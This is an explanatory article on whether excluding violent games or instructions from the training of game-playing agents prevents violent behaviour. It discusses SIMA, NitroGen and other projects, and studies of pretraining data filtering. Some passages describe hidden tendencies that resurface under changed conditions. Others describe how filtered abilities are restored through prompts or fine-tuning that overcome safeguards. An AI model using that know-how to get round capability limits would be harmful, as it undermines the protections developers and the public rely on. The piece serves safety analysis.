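# Keeping violence out of the training of game-playing embodied agents by selecting games and filtering instructions

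## How an agent learns from video games, and where violence can be filtered out

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives a three-dimensional world, virtual or physical, and acts in it through a body or an avatar. Developers often train such agents on commercial video games, which offer large and varied worlds where a crash does no physical damage. These games also contain a lot of fighting, so some developers leave violent titles out of the training set, hoping that an agent that never practises violence will not learn it. Whether this works depends on what an agent learns from recorded play.

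Much of the evidence comes from SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), a Google DeepMind project. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's first agent, which follows short instructions in research environments and in commercial games such as Valheim, a Viking survival game, and No Man's Sky, a space exploration game.

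### From recorded play to a policy

A SIMA agent gets what a human player gets, the picture on the screen, together with a line of text such as "go to the spaceship". It returns key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal record of where things are. The rule that turns picture and text into the next action is the policy, and one can write it as

p(action | image, instruction)

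which reads: the probability of each possible action, given this image and this instruction. ("Image" is shorthand, since many agents also keep some memory of earlier frames.)

All PC games use a keyboard and mouse, so a single policy can move from one game to another. *Game-TARS* (2025) therefore reduces its agent's actions to a few basic keyboard and mouse actions. By contrast, Claudel (2026) reports in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures* that four agents finished Minecraft by writing 2,783 programs, without seeing the screen or pressing a key. The choice of recordings matters most for agents that imitate human play.

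Paid participants supplied most of the recordings for the second SIMA agent, presented in *SIMA 2* (2025). Some played freely and described their own actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with a "setter" giving live instructions and a "solver" carrying them out. The team then cut most of these recordings into spans, each containing a single instruction and the video frames and keyboard and mouse actions from that stretch of play. Newer projects use a similar method. The training examples in *Player-1* (2026) pair a screenshot and a task instruction with the recorded human action, at 200-millisecond intervals, and add written reasoning.

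*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that its Minecraft agent acts 20 times a second, and that a player already facing a tree must hold down the left mouse button for 60 consecutive actions, or three seconds, to obtain one log. If the player first spends 20 steps turning and walking up to the tree, a span with the instruction "gather wood" holds 80 images, 80 actions and two words of text.

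Behavioural cloning trains the policy to reproduce those actions. At each step the training program feeds in the image and the instruction, looks up the probability that the policy gave to the action the player really took, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the policy gave "hold the left button" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. At 0.9 it is 0.11. Training adjusts the network so as to make the sum of these penalties, over all steps of all spans, as small as possible:

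minimise Σ −log p(action at step t | images up to t, instruction)

After many such spans, the policy assigns a high probability to holding the left mouse button when a trunk fills the middle of the screen and the instruction is to collect wood. The penalty compares the policy's keys with the player's and has no term for what the player was trying to achieve. In Minecraft, the left mouse button is labeled "attack" whether the player is hitting a tree or a pig.

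Reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, usually comes later. An agent starting from nothing would almost never find the right sequences by trial and error. Baker and colleagues put the odds that a random policy holds the button for all 60 steps at one half to the power of 60, or about one in a billion billion. Practice becomes useful once a cloned policy can play a little. Each practice task in *SIMA 2* has a saved game state, a text instruction and a function that checks for success. The agent isn't copying human actions at this stage, so a task to bring back meat would reward killing an animal even if no recording had shown a kill and the instruction didn't mention one. The team also tried a version in which one Gemini model invents tasks during play and another scores the resulting videos from 0 to 100. Changing the prompt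 of the model that invents the tasks changes what the agent practises.

### The behavioural prior

A cloned policy also learns what players usually do in a given scene, regardless of their instructions. This gives it a behavioural prior, p(action | image), which is how it tends to act without an instruction.

Abi Raad and colleagues measured the prior's contribution by training an agent with no language input. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, this agent succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the full agent and 60% for expert human players. The judges were strict and failed people who opened an unnecessary menu before following the instruction. The 11% counts only the times when the agent's habits happened to match a task it had no way of knowing, so it doesn't measure the size of the prior. An agent without language is still acting all the time, and a strong habit of swinging at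 animals would appear in this test as failure.

An agent's habits are easier to see in free play. Baker and colleagues trained a policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, then let it play for an hour at a time without instructions. It chopped trees and crafted planks, but it also killed zombies and hunted wild animals. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a model on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. Their model also takes no language input. Of its 30 test tasks, 11 are fights, which it must recognise from the picture alone.

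How much an instruction can do against such habits depends on the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to split the policy of a robot into two factors:

p(action | image, instruction) = p(action | image) × [p(instruction | image, action) / p(instruction | image)]

The first factor is the prior. The fraction in brackets measures how much better the instruction fits this action than it fits the scene as a whole. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses a similar split, and treats the prior as the range of things one could do in a scene, which language then narrows. If the scene already makes the task clear, the fraction is close to 1 and the policy relies on the prior. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, where the next step is obvious without an instruction.

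Lian and colleagues tested this by hiding the instructions from a robot model during training. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model given instructions. On tasks where the same arrangement of objects allowed several different goals, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% for the model given instructions. The tests used robot arms rather than game characters, but the same algebra applies. A zombie at close range is probably more like a scene that suggests one goal than one that allows several, since most recorded players will have fought or fled, whatever they had set out to do.

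Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, met the problem in a Minecraft agent that did take instructions. It often ignored them and simply carried on with its prior behaviour. Their remedy, which SIMA shares, is classifier-free guidance. At every step the policy runs twice, once with the instruction and once with a blank in its place. Writing s for the raw scores that the network gives to each action before it converts them into probabilities, the rule is

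guided score = s(image, instruction) + λ × [s(image, instruction) − s(image, blank)]

The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At zero, the policy is unchanged; above zero, the agent favours actions that the instruction makes more likely over those it would have taken anyway. For one network to produce both sets of scores, it must sometimes be trained with the instruction left blank. Lifshitz and colleagues dropped the goal 10% of the time, while *GATS* (2024) dropped the text 2% of the time and set λ to 0.5.

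Suppose a tree and a deer are both in view, and with a blank instruction the policy has a 50% chance of walking to the tree and a 50% chance of going after the deer. With "gather wood", the chances become 80% and 20%. *ACG* (2025) gives the same rule in terms of probabilities, multiplying each instructed probability by the ratio of the instructed to the uninstructed probability raised to the power λ, then rescaling the results to sum to one. With λ = 1, the chances become 94% for the tree and 6% for the deer.

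In SIMA's research environments, the agent followed instructions noticeably worse without guidance, though still far better than the agent with no language. In robotics the gains vary. In *CogACT2* (2026), guidance on the instruction raised success from 70.7% to 74.0% on one test, where a model trained in clean scenes was tested in randomised ones, but it made no real difference in clean scenes. Too much guidance does harm, and *Habilis-β* (2026) warns of "overly aggressive motion", meaning that the robot moves too forcefully.

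Guidance does not change the network itself. In the example, the network still has an even pull towards the deer when the instruction is blank, and if the instruction were "hunt the deer", the same formula would make the agent more likely to hunt it.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer who wants less violence in the finished agent has five places to act.

- Title selection settles which whole games enter the training set. Abi Raad and colleagues avoided some violent games of scientific interest and drew up behavioural "red lines" for the rest.
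- Within a game that stays in, the developer can cut particular stretches of play. The tools exist, though for other purposes: Magne and colleagues discarded stretches with too few button presses, and Baker and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,800 labelled frames to throw out unsuitable video.
- Instruction filtering removes or rewords text, such as orders to fight. It cannot reach training that uses no text, as in the first stage of *APT* (2026), where a robot's action network learns from images and actions alone.
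- The developer picks the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the checks that decide what counts as success. Where a model invents the tasks, its prompt is the thing to control.
- Limits at use include refusing certain commands, turning guidance up or down, and restricting who may run the agent and where. Google DeepMind kept the first SIMA agent in a closed environment and released the second as a limited preview to a small group of academics and game developers.

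These measures act on different parts of the formula. Dropping a title or a stretch of play removes pairs of image and action, so it changes the prior. Rewording an instruction leaves the prior unchanged, because the pairs stay in the data. If a fight is relabeled "protect the camp", the policy still learns to produce those actions in front of that image, and only the instruction that prompts them is different. Deleting the whole span along with its instruction is equivalent to cutting a stretch of play. Limits applied when the agent is in use don't change what it has learned. Each kind of filter also makes mistakes. For instance, a span labeled "gather wood" may include the player hitting a boar on the way to the tree.

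### Capability, disposition, and what "removed" would mean

An agent's capability is what it can do when directed, while its disposition is what it tends to do unprompted or agrees to do when asked. The two need separate measurements. Researchers can test disposition by placing the agent among animals and computer-controlled characters with a blank or peaceful instruction and counting its attacks, then ordering an attack and seeing whether it tries. They can test capability by counting how many of the ordered attacks succeed.

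The SIMA 2 agent is weak at combat, which the team attributes partly to the motor difficulty of the tasks. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player typically has to crouch, approach from downwind, strike quickly, and chase the deer if it bolts. An agent that fails at this may be trying as hard as it can, so a poor combat score is weak evidence of whether an agent is willing to fight.

An agent that shows no violence in a test may have had its violent tendency removed or only hidden. The tendency is *removed* if the agent does not attack under ordinary conditions and still does not attack when conditions change in ways that neither ask for violence nor teach it, such as a blank instruction, an unfamiliar game, a different guidance strength, or further training on peaceful tasks. It is *hidden* if the agent looks just as peaceful under ordinary conditions but attacks again after one of these changes.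 In terms of the formula, removal means that p(attack | image) is itself low, while hiding means that it remains high and an instruction or an outside limit is suppressing the attacks. One clear relapse is enough to show that the tendency was hidden, but evidence of removal is only as good as the range of conditions tested.

Training may remove an agent's tendency to act violently without removing its skill at violence. For example, an agent might kill a deer when asked but never harm one otherwise. A natural way to test for the skill is to train the agent on a few recorded fights and compare its progress with that of a similar agent that was never trained on fighting before. If the first agent learns much faster, it already had some of the skill.

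An experiment by Baker and colleagues shows why not seeing a skill in a test is weak evidence that an agent lacks it. They started with a cloned Minecraft policy that could obtain only four of the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe (logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables), and trained it further with rewards for the whole sequence. The agent went on to craft diamond pickaxes when they added a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, but never got past the first four items without the penalty. They think the original policy probably already had other skills that it did not display, and that training on the first four items erased them unless the penalty protected them. But the penalty also kept the agent exploring in a human-like way, so it may have learned some of the later skills during the further training.

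## What game-agent projects have reported about excluding violence

The SIMA project has published the fullest account of keeping violent games out of an agent's training, though it is only a few sentences long. Teams at Nvidia and ByteDance have trained comparable agents on games with a lot of fighting and have not reported excluding any for violence.

### What the SIMA team left out

Abi Raad and colleagues wanted open-world and sandbox games that call for many different skills, but they avoided games with harmful content, such as "extreme violence". They passed over violent games that were of scientific interest. They drew up behavioural "red-lines" with their ethics and safety teams, and used no game whose content crossed one.

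The team therefore used the red lines to accept or reject whole games. It describes no step that cut fights from the recordings of accepted games.

The team published neither its red lines nor the names of the games it rejected, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much violence it allowed. Its two descriptions of the policy also differ slightly. A rule against "extreme violence" would allow most of the fighting in ordinary adventure games, while avoiding "violent environments" sounds stricter. The games the team accepted fit the looser reading.

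The team also left games out for reasons other than content. It needed a first-person or over-the-shoulder view, which ruled out StarCraft II and Dota 2, two battle games that earlier AI researchers had used heavily. It also trained on games whose developers had become partners, so a well-known shooter could be missing from the list because of its violence or because the team had no deal with its publisher.

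The team lists training on games with violent, explicit or otherwise harmful behaviour as a risk, along with learning from stereotyped depictions of people. It doesn't say how violent games would cause harm, or whether it worried that the agent would become more inclined to attack or more capable of attacking.

The team is confident that it can minimise the ethical risks because of both its choice of training data and the closed environment in which the agent runs. It doesn't claim that excluding violence is enough by itself. It also lists continuous safety evaluations among its precautions, but the published results cover only how often agents completed their tasks. Without a count of unprompted attacks, the results can't show whether the exclusion made a difference.

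One of the team's experiments could have been adapted to answer this question. The team used title exclusion to measure how well skills carry over to a new game. It trained each of several agents on all the environments but one, then tested it in the one left out. Counting attacks in Valheim by the agent that had trained without that game would have given some direct evidence. The team instead reported success rates, and found that the agents kept general skills such as navigation but were weaker at skills specific to the missing game.

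Some of these agents had still been exposed to the game left out of their training, because they shared image-processing components that the team had tuned on images from some of the environments. An agent could therefore have no practice in a game while part of its network had already adapted to how the game looks. Goat Simulator 3 was an exception because the team had kept it out of that tuning. A strict exclusion would have to cover the data used to train every component, including those trained before the policy.

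### The games that stayed in

The accepted games include a good deal of violence. In Valheim, players hunt animals and must defeat mythological monsters to advance. In Goat Simulator 3, players control a goat that can headbutt things, and most of the quests involve causing havoc. In Teardown, players carry out a series of heists in a world where everything can break. Satisfactory is mainly about building factories, but players also travel through increasingly hostile territory.

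The other three commercial games in the 2024 report are No Man's Sky, Hydroneer (a mining game) and Wobbly Life, in which the player does odd jobs to save up for a house. The team kept Hydroneer and Wobbly Life out of the main agent's training to try the agent on unfamiliar games. This was sensible for testing, but it meant the agent trained on Valheim and not on two of the gentlest games in the collection.

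Judging by the team's descriptions, the victims in these games are mostly animals and monsters. The 2024 results also cover only single-player interactions, so the agent had no other player's character to attack. The list of games fits a rule against realistic violence towards people and a rule against gore equally well. The choice of rule matters for what an agent learns, because a rule about victims changes which targets it practises attacking. A bloody kill and a bloodless one can take the same key presses, so a rule about gore may change little more than how the result looks on screen.

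The training list in *SIMA 2* keeps six of the seven commercial games, including Valheim, which involves hunting and killing monsters. It adds Space Engineers, where an astronaut mines and builds with a drill, a grinder and a welder. Hydroneer and Wobbly Life are now among the training games. Teardown is no longer on the list, but this isn't clear evidence of a stricter policy towards crime and destruction, because the team gives no reason for the change and still thanks Teardown's makers as partners.

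The second report does not restate the exclusion of violent games. Its passage on responsibility mentions work with an internal responsibility team, the agent's ability to improve itself, and the limited release. The simplest explanation is that the old policy carried over with most of the old games and nobody saw a need to repeat it, but readers cannot confirm this. The second agent can also practise tasks that a Gemini model invents, which the 2024 policy did not have to cover.

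Google DeepMind also began a research partnership in 2026 on EVE Online, a space game in which players fight wars against one another. This differs considerably from the single-player hunting and building in the SIMA games. The partnership alone does not show that the exclusion has ended, because the 2024 policy concerned what an agent trains on, and a company can study a game or test agents in it without training them on recordings of its wars.

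### Combat as a scored skill

The SIMA team grades its agents on combat, among other skills. In the 2024 evaluation of 1,485 tasks, combat was one of the harder skills, along with using tools and building. The team attributes the difficulty to the precise actions and spatial understanding that these skills need. The second report defines combat as fighting enemies or hunting, and gives "defeat a greyling" (a small forest monster in Valheim), "hunt a deer" and "hunt a hog" as sample instructions.

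The way the team wrote its tests helps explain why they include fighting. Abi Raad and colleagues started with common English verbs and added verbs that came up during play. Players of a survival game hunt and fight, so a list built this way will probably include words for both unless someone removes them. The project's goal also helps explain the fighting, since the team wants an agent that can do anything a person can do in any simulated 3D world.

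The SIMA 2 team left out violent games but treats its agent's low combat score as a shortcoming with room for improvement. Since a team trying to produce an agent that cannot fight would have welcomed that score, the two choices are consistent only if the team was worried about something narrower than fighting in general, perhaps extreme content or attacks that nobody ordered.

The combat score is also only a rough measure of how much fighting an agent can do. The team assigned each task to one category, even though most tasks need several skills. An order to collect meat, for example, could count as resource gathering and still require a kill. When the SIMA 2 team lifted the time limits for its human players, their combat results improved substantially, so the test also partly measures how quickly a player can finish.

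Unprompted violence would be hard to detect from these scores. The automatic tests check for signs that the agent followed its instructions, such as the text a game displays when the player picks up wood, so an agent that killed a deer on the way to the wood could still pass. The strict human judges of 2024 would have failed that agent, but the scores would not distinguish a needless kill from opening an unnecessary menu.

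### Projects that report no content screen

NitroGen differs most from SIMA. Magne and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, collected 71,000 hours of public video in which players display their controller inputs on the screen. They searched by keyword, aimed for a wide variety of games, genres and skill levels, and reported no check for violent content.

The team cut the recordings for a technical reason. A model trained on all the raw video predicted "do nothing" too often, so they kept a stretch of video only if the player was pressing a button or moving a stick during at least half of its time steps. This left 55% of the material, or about 40,000 hours.

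Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of those hours, or roughly 14,000. Platform games account for another 18.4% and action-adventure games for 9.2%. These figures are only a loose guide to the amount of violence. Action role-playing games usually have many fights, but their players also walk around, talk to characters and sort through their equipment. Many platform games have enemies to defeat too, so the share of fighting in the whole collection could be higher or lower than 34.9%.

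Although the filter takes no account of content, it may well have raised that share, because fights tend to keep a player's hands busier than conversations and pauses do. Suppose that 30 of every 100 recorded minutes are fighting, and that the filter keeps 90% of the fighting and 40% of everything else. It then keeps 27 minutes of fighting and 28 minutes of other play. The total is 55 minutes, as in the real data, but the share of fighting has risen from 30% to 49%. The split in this example is invented, and Magne and colleagues do not report the real one.

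Fighting is also prominent in NitroGen's tests, which include 11 combat tasks, 10 navigation tasks and 9 tasks that depend on the mechanics of a particular game. The combat tasks include fights against bosses (unusually strong enemies). The team discusses its data's tilt towards action games as a limit on performance, because the model may do worse in strategy and simulation games, which need more planning. The team has also released the data and the trained model to the public, so anyone can download NitroGen and run it or train it further, whereas Google DeepMind can still decide who uses a SIMA agent.

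*Game-TARS*, from ByteDance, describes an agent trained on more than 500 games, including shooting games. For the part of the data that covers the most games, the team favoured games that require reasoning and tried to choose a diverse set. The paper states no policy on violent content.

The team routinely uses violent tasks to test its agent. Combat is one of its three kinds of Minecraft task, along with exploring and handling objects, and using menus. The agent completed 66% of the combat tasks, against 32% for the best earlier system in the comparison. The team also scored it in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, and praised its dodging and peeking round corners. The team's example of the agent's long-term memory shows it tracking foxes while killing them.

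The ByteDance team kept repetitive play in the training data but gave it less weight. Players mostly repeat their last action, so a policy can score well in training by copying the previous step. To prevent this, the team halves the weight of an action each time it repeats. Holding down the left mouse button for 60 steps to chop a tree then has a total weight of about 2, because the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. In a 60-step fight where the player switches to a different action every three steps, each group of three has a weight of 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75, and the 20 groups add up to 35. Under these assumptions, the fight has more than 17 times the weight of the tree chopping.

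In the team's own comparison, the new weighting raised success on combat tasks from 14.5% to 22.2%, but success on exploring and handling objects only from 44.9% to 46.2%. The team says the agent improved because it no longer gets stuck repeating itself. That could explain the whole gain, though the heavier weight on fast, varied play might also have helped. Either way, the team made the change without regard to violence, and it improved the agent's fighting more than its other skills.

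*Lumine* (2025), also from ByteDance, presents an agent trained on a single game, Genshin Impact, a fantasy role-playing game with real-time combat. Paid players started new accounts, completed the main story of the first region and explored more than 80% of its map. From their 2,424 hours of recordings, the team removed 95% of the idle actions and clips in which the camera mostly shook, which left 1,731 hours.

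Selecting games does little to keep violence out of a project like this, which trains on only one game. The developer has to either accept the game's fights or cut them out of the recordings. The Lumine team said it preferred to keep odd material such as aimless wandering and poor decisions, arguing that it makes the agent more robust by showing it situations that efficient play would miss. The same argument would count against cutting fights, although the team does not apply it to them.

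Lumine also learned to fight early in its training. It first learned to interact with objects, then learned basic combat and how to use menus, and only later learned to navigate. The data in this first stage was mostly images paired with actions, and the agent learned combat without the team having to single it out.

The table sets the five projects side by side.

| Project | Commercial games in training | What its filtering targets | How it tests combat | Stated exclusion of violent content |
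|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA, 2024 (Abi Raad and colleagues) | Five, including Valheim and Teardown | Low-quality recordings | One of the scored skills | Yes: extreme violence, plus unpublished red lines |
| *SIMA 2* | Seven, including Valheim | Low-quality recordings; practice tasks too hard for people | One of eight skills shown | Not restated |
| NitroGen (Magne and colleagues) | More than 1,000 | Stretches with too few inputs | 11 of 30 tasks | None reported |
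| *Game-TARS* | More than 500, including shooters | Reasoning text that does not lead to the player's action | Minecraft combat and VizDoom | None reported |
| *Lumine* | Genshin Impact | Idle actions and camera shake | Combat among the instructed tasks | None in its account of pre-training |

### Filtering the instructions

Neither SIMA report describes removing or rewording orders to fight. In 2024 the team resized its images, used rules of thumb to drop low-quality recordings, and adjusted how much each environment and collection counted in training. An independent committee reviewed the ethics and privacy of the data collection for the people involved, including their pay. The second report describes much the same steps. For reinforcement learning, the team also dropped practice tasks that a person could not finish within the time limit, but this rule would keep any hunting task that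 a person could finish in time.

Some indirect evidence suggests that words for fighting stayed in the first agent's training text. The SIMA 2 team explains that the earlier agent learned language from scratch, so it could follow only instructions whose vocabulary appeared in the annotated recordings. If the annotations had contained no words for hunting or fighting, the agent could not have connected such an instruction with an action. It could still have passed an occasional combat task out of habit, but it would be strange to test combat after removing every instruction that could teach the agent what the words mean.

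An instruction filter would have nothing to work on in NitroGen, and little in Lumine's 1,731 hours of pre-training, which are mostly unlabelled.

Lumine's later stages show that sorting play by activity is practical. Annotators labeled stretches of play in 165 hours of recordings with 38 predefined categories of activity. The team trained a classifier on these labels, ran it over all the raw recordings, and used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to write captions. After further filtering, this produced 200 hours of play with matching instructions. The team did this to connect actions with language, but a developer could use the same method to find and discard fights if the categories separated fighting from other activities well enough.

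Game-TARS went further in editing text, but it edited the agent's written reasoning rather than its instructions. Where the model had failed to predict the player's next action, the team had it write a candidate thought. They kept the thought only if the model then predicted the action correctly, and a language model rewrote the remaining thoughts to make them shorter and clearer. A thought about killing a fox would pass this check if it led the model to predict the right mouse click. Replacing the check with one that rejects violent thoughts would be a small technical change, but the mouse click would remain in the training data.

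The only exclusion of violence documented in the SIMA, NitroGen and Game-TARS reports is the SIMA team's decision in 2024 to leave out whole games. None of the reports describes a developer keeping a game but filtering out the instructions to fight in it.

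## The case that leaving violence out prevents it from being learned

The argument for leaving violence out is that an agent cannot use a skill that nothing in its training taught it. The SIMA team does not make this argument explicitly, but researchers who filter the text that language models learn from do. In *Deep Ignorance*, its announcement of one such study, the non-profit research group EleutherAI says, for example, that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses a request.

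### Fighting as a skill that needs practice

If none of the recorded players stalked an animal, behavioural cloning does not train the policy to stalk. The agent might still swing at an animal by accident, or because the scene looks like something else it has seen, but a successful hunt takes a series of correct actions at the right moments.

An agent is unlikely to pick up a skill with many stages without practising it. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, takes a crouch, a downwind approach, a quick strike and often a chase, and according to *SIMA 2* it also takes some luck. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the stages are independent and an agent with no hunting practice gets each of the four right one time in five. It will catch a deer about once in 625 hunts. An agent that gets each stage right four times in five will succeed in 41% of hunts.

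The same team has better evidence that skill in these worlds has to be trained. It ran its automatic tests on two Gemini models that had not been trained on game actions. The smaller model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Some failures may have come from trouble with the format for key presses. But learning from an enormous amount of text and images did not make these models competent players, so a model that has only read about hunting would probably hunt poorly too.

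The finished SIMA 2 agent's low combat score is weaker support for this case than it looks. The agent trained on Valheim, so its score shows that combat is hard to learn from examples, but not what happens without any.

Simple fighting also seems to carry over from one game to another. When the team tested the first SIMA agent in Minecraft, which it had never trained on, the only kinds of task it completed were harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The second agent fought spiders, zombies and skeletons there. Both agents had trained on Valheim, so leaving out one violent game may achieve little if another game in the collection teaches the same thing.

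Even if excluding violence from training keeps an agent from learning how to fight, the agent may still be willing to attack. Exclusion could also make it less inclined to attack, since a policy that has only seen players walk past animals should give attacking a low probability. But that is a separate claim, and the difficulty of combat is not evidence for it.

### Exclusion tested in language models

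The obvious experiment is to train two agents identically, except that one agent's training includes no fighting. None of the game projects described above has reported doing this. Researchers have run similar experiments with language models, removing a subject from the training text and comparing the result with a model trained on the full text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data. They listed telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and discarded every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a model checked the flagged documents in the final stage, and the team removed only 5% of that stage's documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion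 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The team tested the models with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can mislead. On the original version of this one, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among the four options should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

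Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They then trained a model they describe as "medium" in size, without giving a parameter count. Its accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy.

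The filtered model kept two thirds of that small lead. The unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the test had little room to show a large effect. The choice of filter also mattered. When the team added the classifier that was best at sorting sample documents as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. The team suspects that the sample documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real training text.

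Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more finely. They chose medicine as a harmless subject to remove and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For one set of models, they removed whole medical documents. For another, they blanked out only the medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document.

The largest model trained on text with medical phrases blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size. After some training on answering questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The phrase-level filter slightly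 lowered their scores in biology but did not affect their scores in other subjects.

Leaving out whole games is closer to removing documents than to removing phrases, and the SIMA team filtered even less strictly, because the hunts and monsters of Valheim stayed in. Rathi and Radford also point out that GPT-2, an older language model trained on English pages, still picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases quoted in them. Similarly, a few recorded players who hit a boar on the way to a tree might teach an agent something about fighting. Lumine's agent learned basic combat before it learned to navigate, which suggests that the simplest kind of fighting doesn't need much data.

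In all three studies, exclusion reduced the target ability with little or no measured loss elsewhere. But the models were small by 2026 standards, and most of what they lost was factual knowledge.

### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

The results are less encouraging for a much larger model and a more practical skill, hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly three trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights (the trained parameters) so that anyone could run and modify it. To limit misuse, the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

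Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, a gain of about 57 points. The released version solved 81%, so the cuts reduced that gain by less than 10 points.

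The exclusion looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. Moonshot was also only trying to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and by its own count a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7%. But the model still solved four out of five hacking tasks, so the exclusion did not keep it from learning to hack. The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested the model on three simulated computer networks built for practising attacks, and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that no earlier open-weight model had reached this level.

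This was not a clean test of exclusion, because the base model may already have learned a good deal about hacking before Moonshot removed the cyberattack material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, whereas the three studies above trained their models from scratch. But Kimi K3, with the same base, solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the improvement came during further training, which excluded the cyberattack material and, according to Maier, included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

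Kimi K3 may be an accidental case of exclusion. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for why K3 was good at most things but poor at hacking. K3 may have been trained largely on answers written by Anthropic's Claude models, and because Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, the training data would have contained few answers to them. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the shortage of such answers held the skill down only until the next round of training.

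The difference probably exists because a model can rebuild some abilities from other things it knows, but not all of them. A model can't work out from general reading which drug treats a rare disease, so if every mention is removed from the training text, it can only make something up. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, an answer they describe as mostly coherent but totally false. Exploiting a software flaw also takes some special knowledge, but much of the work is reading code, guessing where it will break, writing a short program and trying again. Any model trained to program gets a lot of practice at this.

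O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but fails for tendencies that need no such knowledge, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests. They were trying to explain why filtering out toxic text had sometimes left other researchers with models that were easier to attack. Rathi and Radford add that their filter finds text *about* medicine, which is only a stand-in for text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of the passages that help may not look medical.

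Fighting in a game combines specific knowledge with movements used in ordinary play. Deer in Valheim, for example, notice a hunter who comes from upwind, and an agent that never saw a hunt would probably approach from the wrong side unless it had read the advice somewhere. Critics of exclusion start by pointing out that attacking and using objects share many movements, such as turning to face something, walking up to it and clicking. Timing a blow against an enemy that dodges and hits back falls between the two, and building a house gives little practice at it. Exclusion is therefore much more likely to prevent skilled combat with an opponent that resists than to prevent an agent from hitting a farm animal that stands still.

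### Supplying the missing ability later

One objection is that anyone who wants the missing ability can restore it by describing it in the prompt or training the model further. Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, raises this point himself in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution when it is insufficient by itself for models with public weights. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

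A prompt can easily supply factual knowledge that was filtered out of training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. This did prevent the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team trained a model on the forbidden subject and also gave it the abstract.

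A prompt should be less useful for restoring a motor skill. The untrained Gemini models could read instructions but still failed at more than nine tasks in ten. An agent could learn from a deer-hunting guide to stay downwind, but not how to time the strike. A prompt becomes more useful once the agent has the movements. The *SIMA 2* team paired its agent with a larger Gemini model and gave the pair a diagram of how to build a campfire, and the agent gathered the materials and built one. It had already learned to walk, gather and use menus in training, and the diagram supplied the plan. A plan for a fight might work the same way for an agent that had learned the movements from peaceful games.

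Further training is the more serious threat. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. The team doesn't consider this much training in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the team notes that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. It expects good data to be harder to get than computing power. The makers of the biology collection and its related tests reported spending over $200,000 on them.

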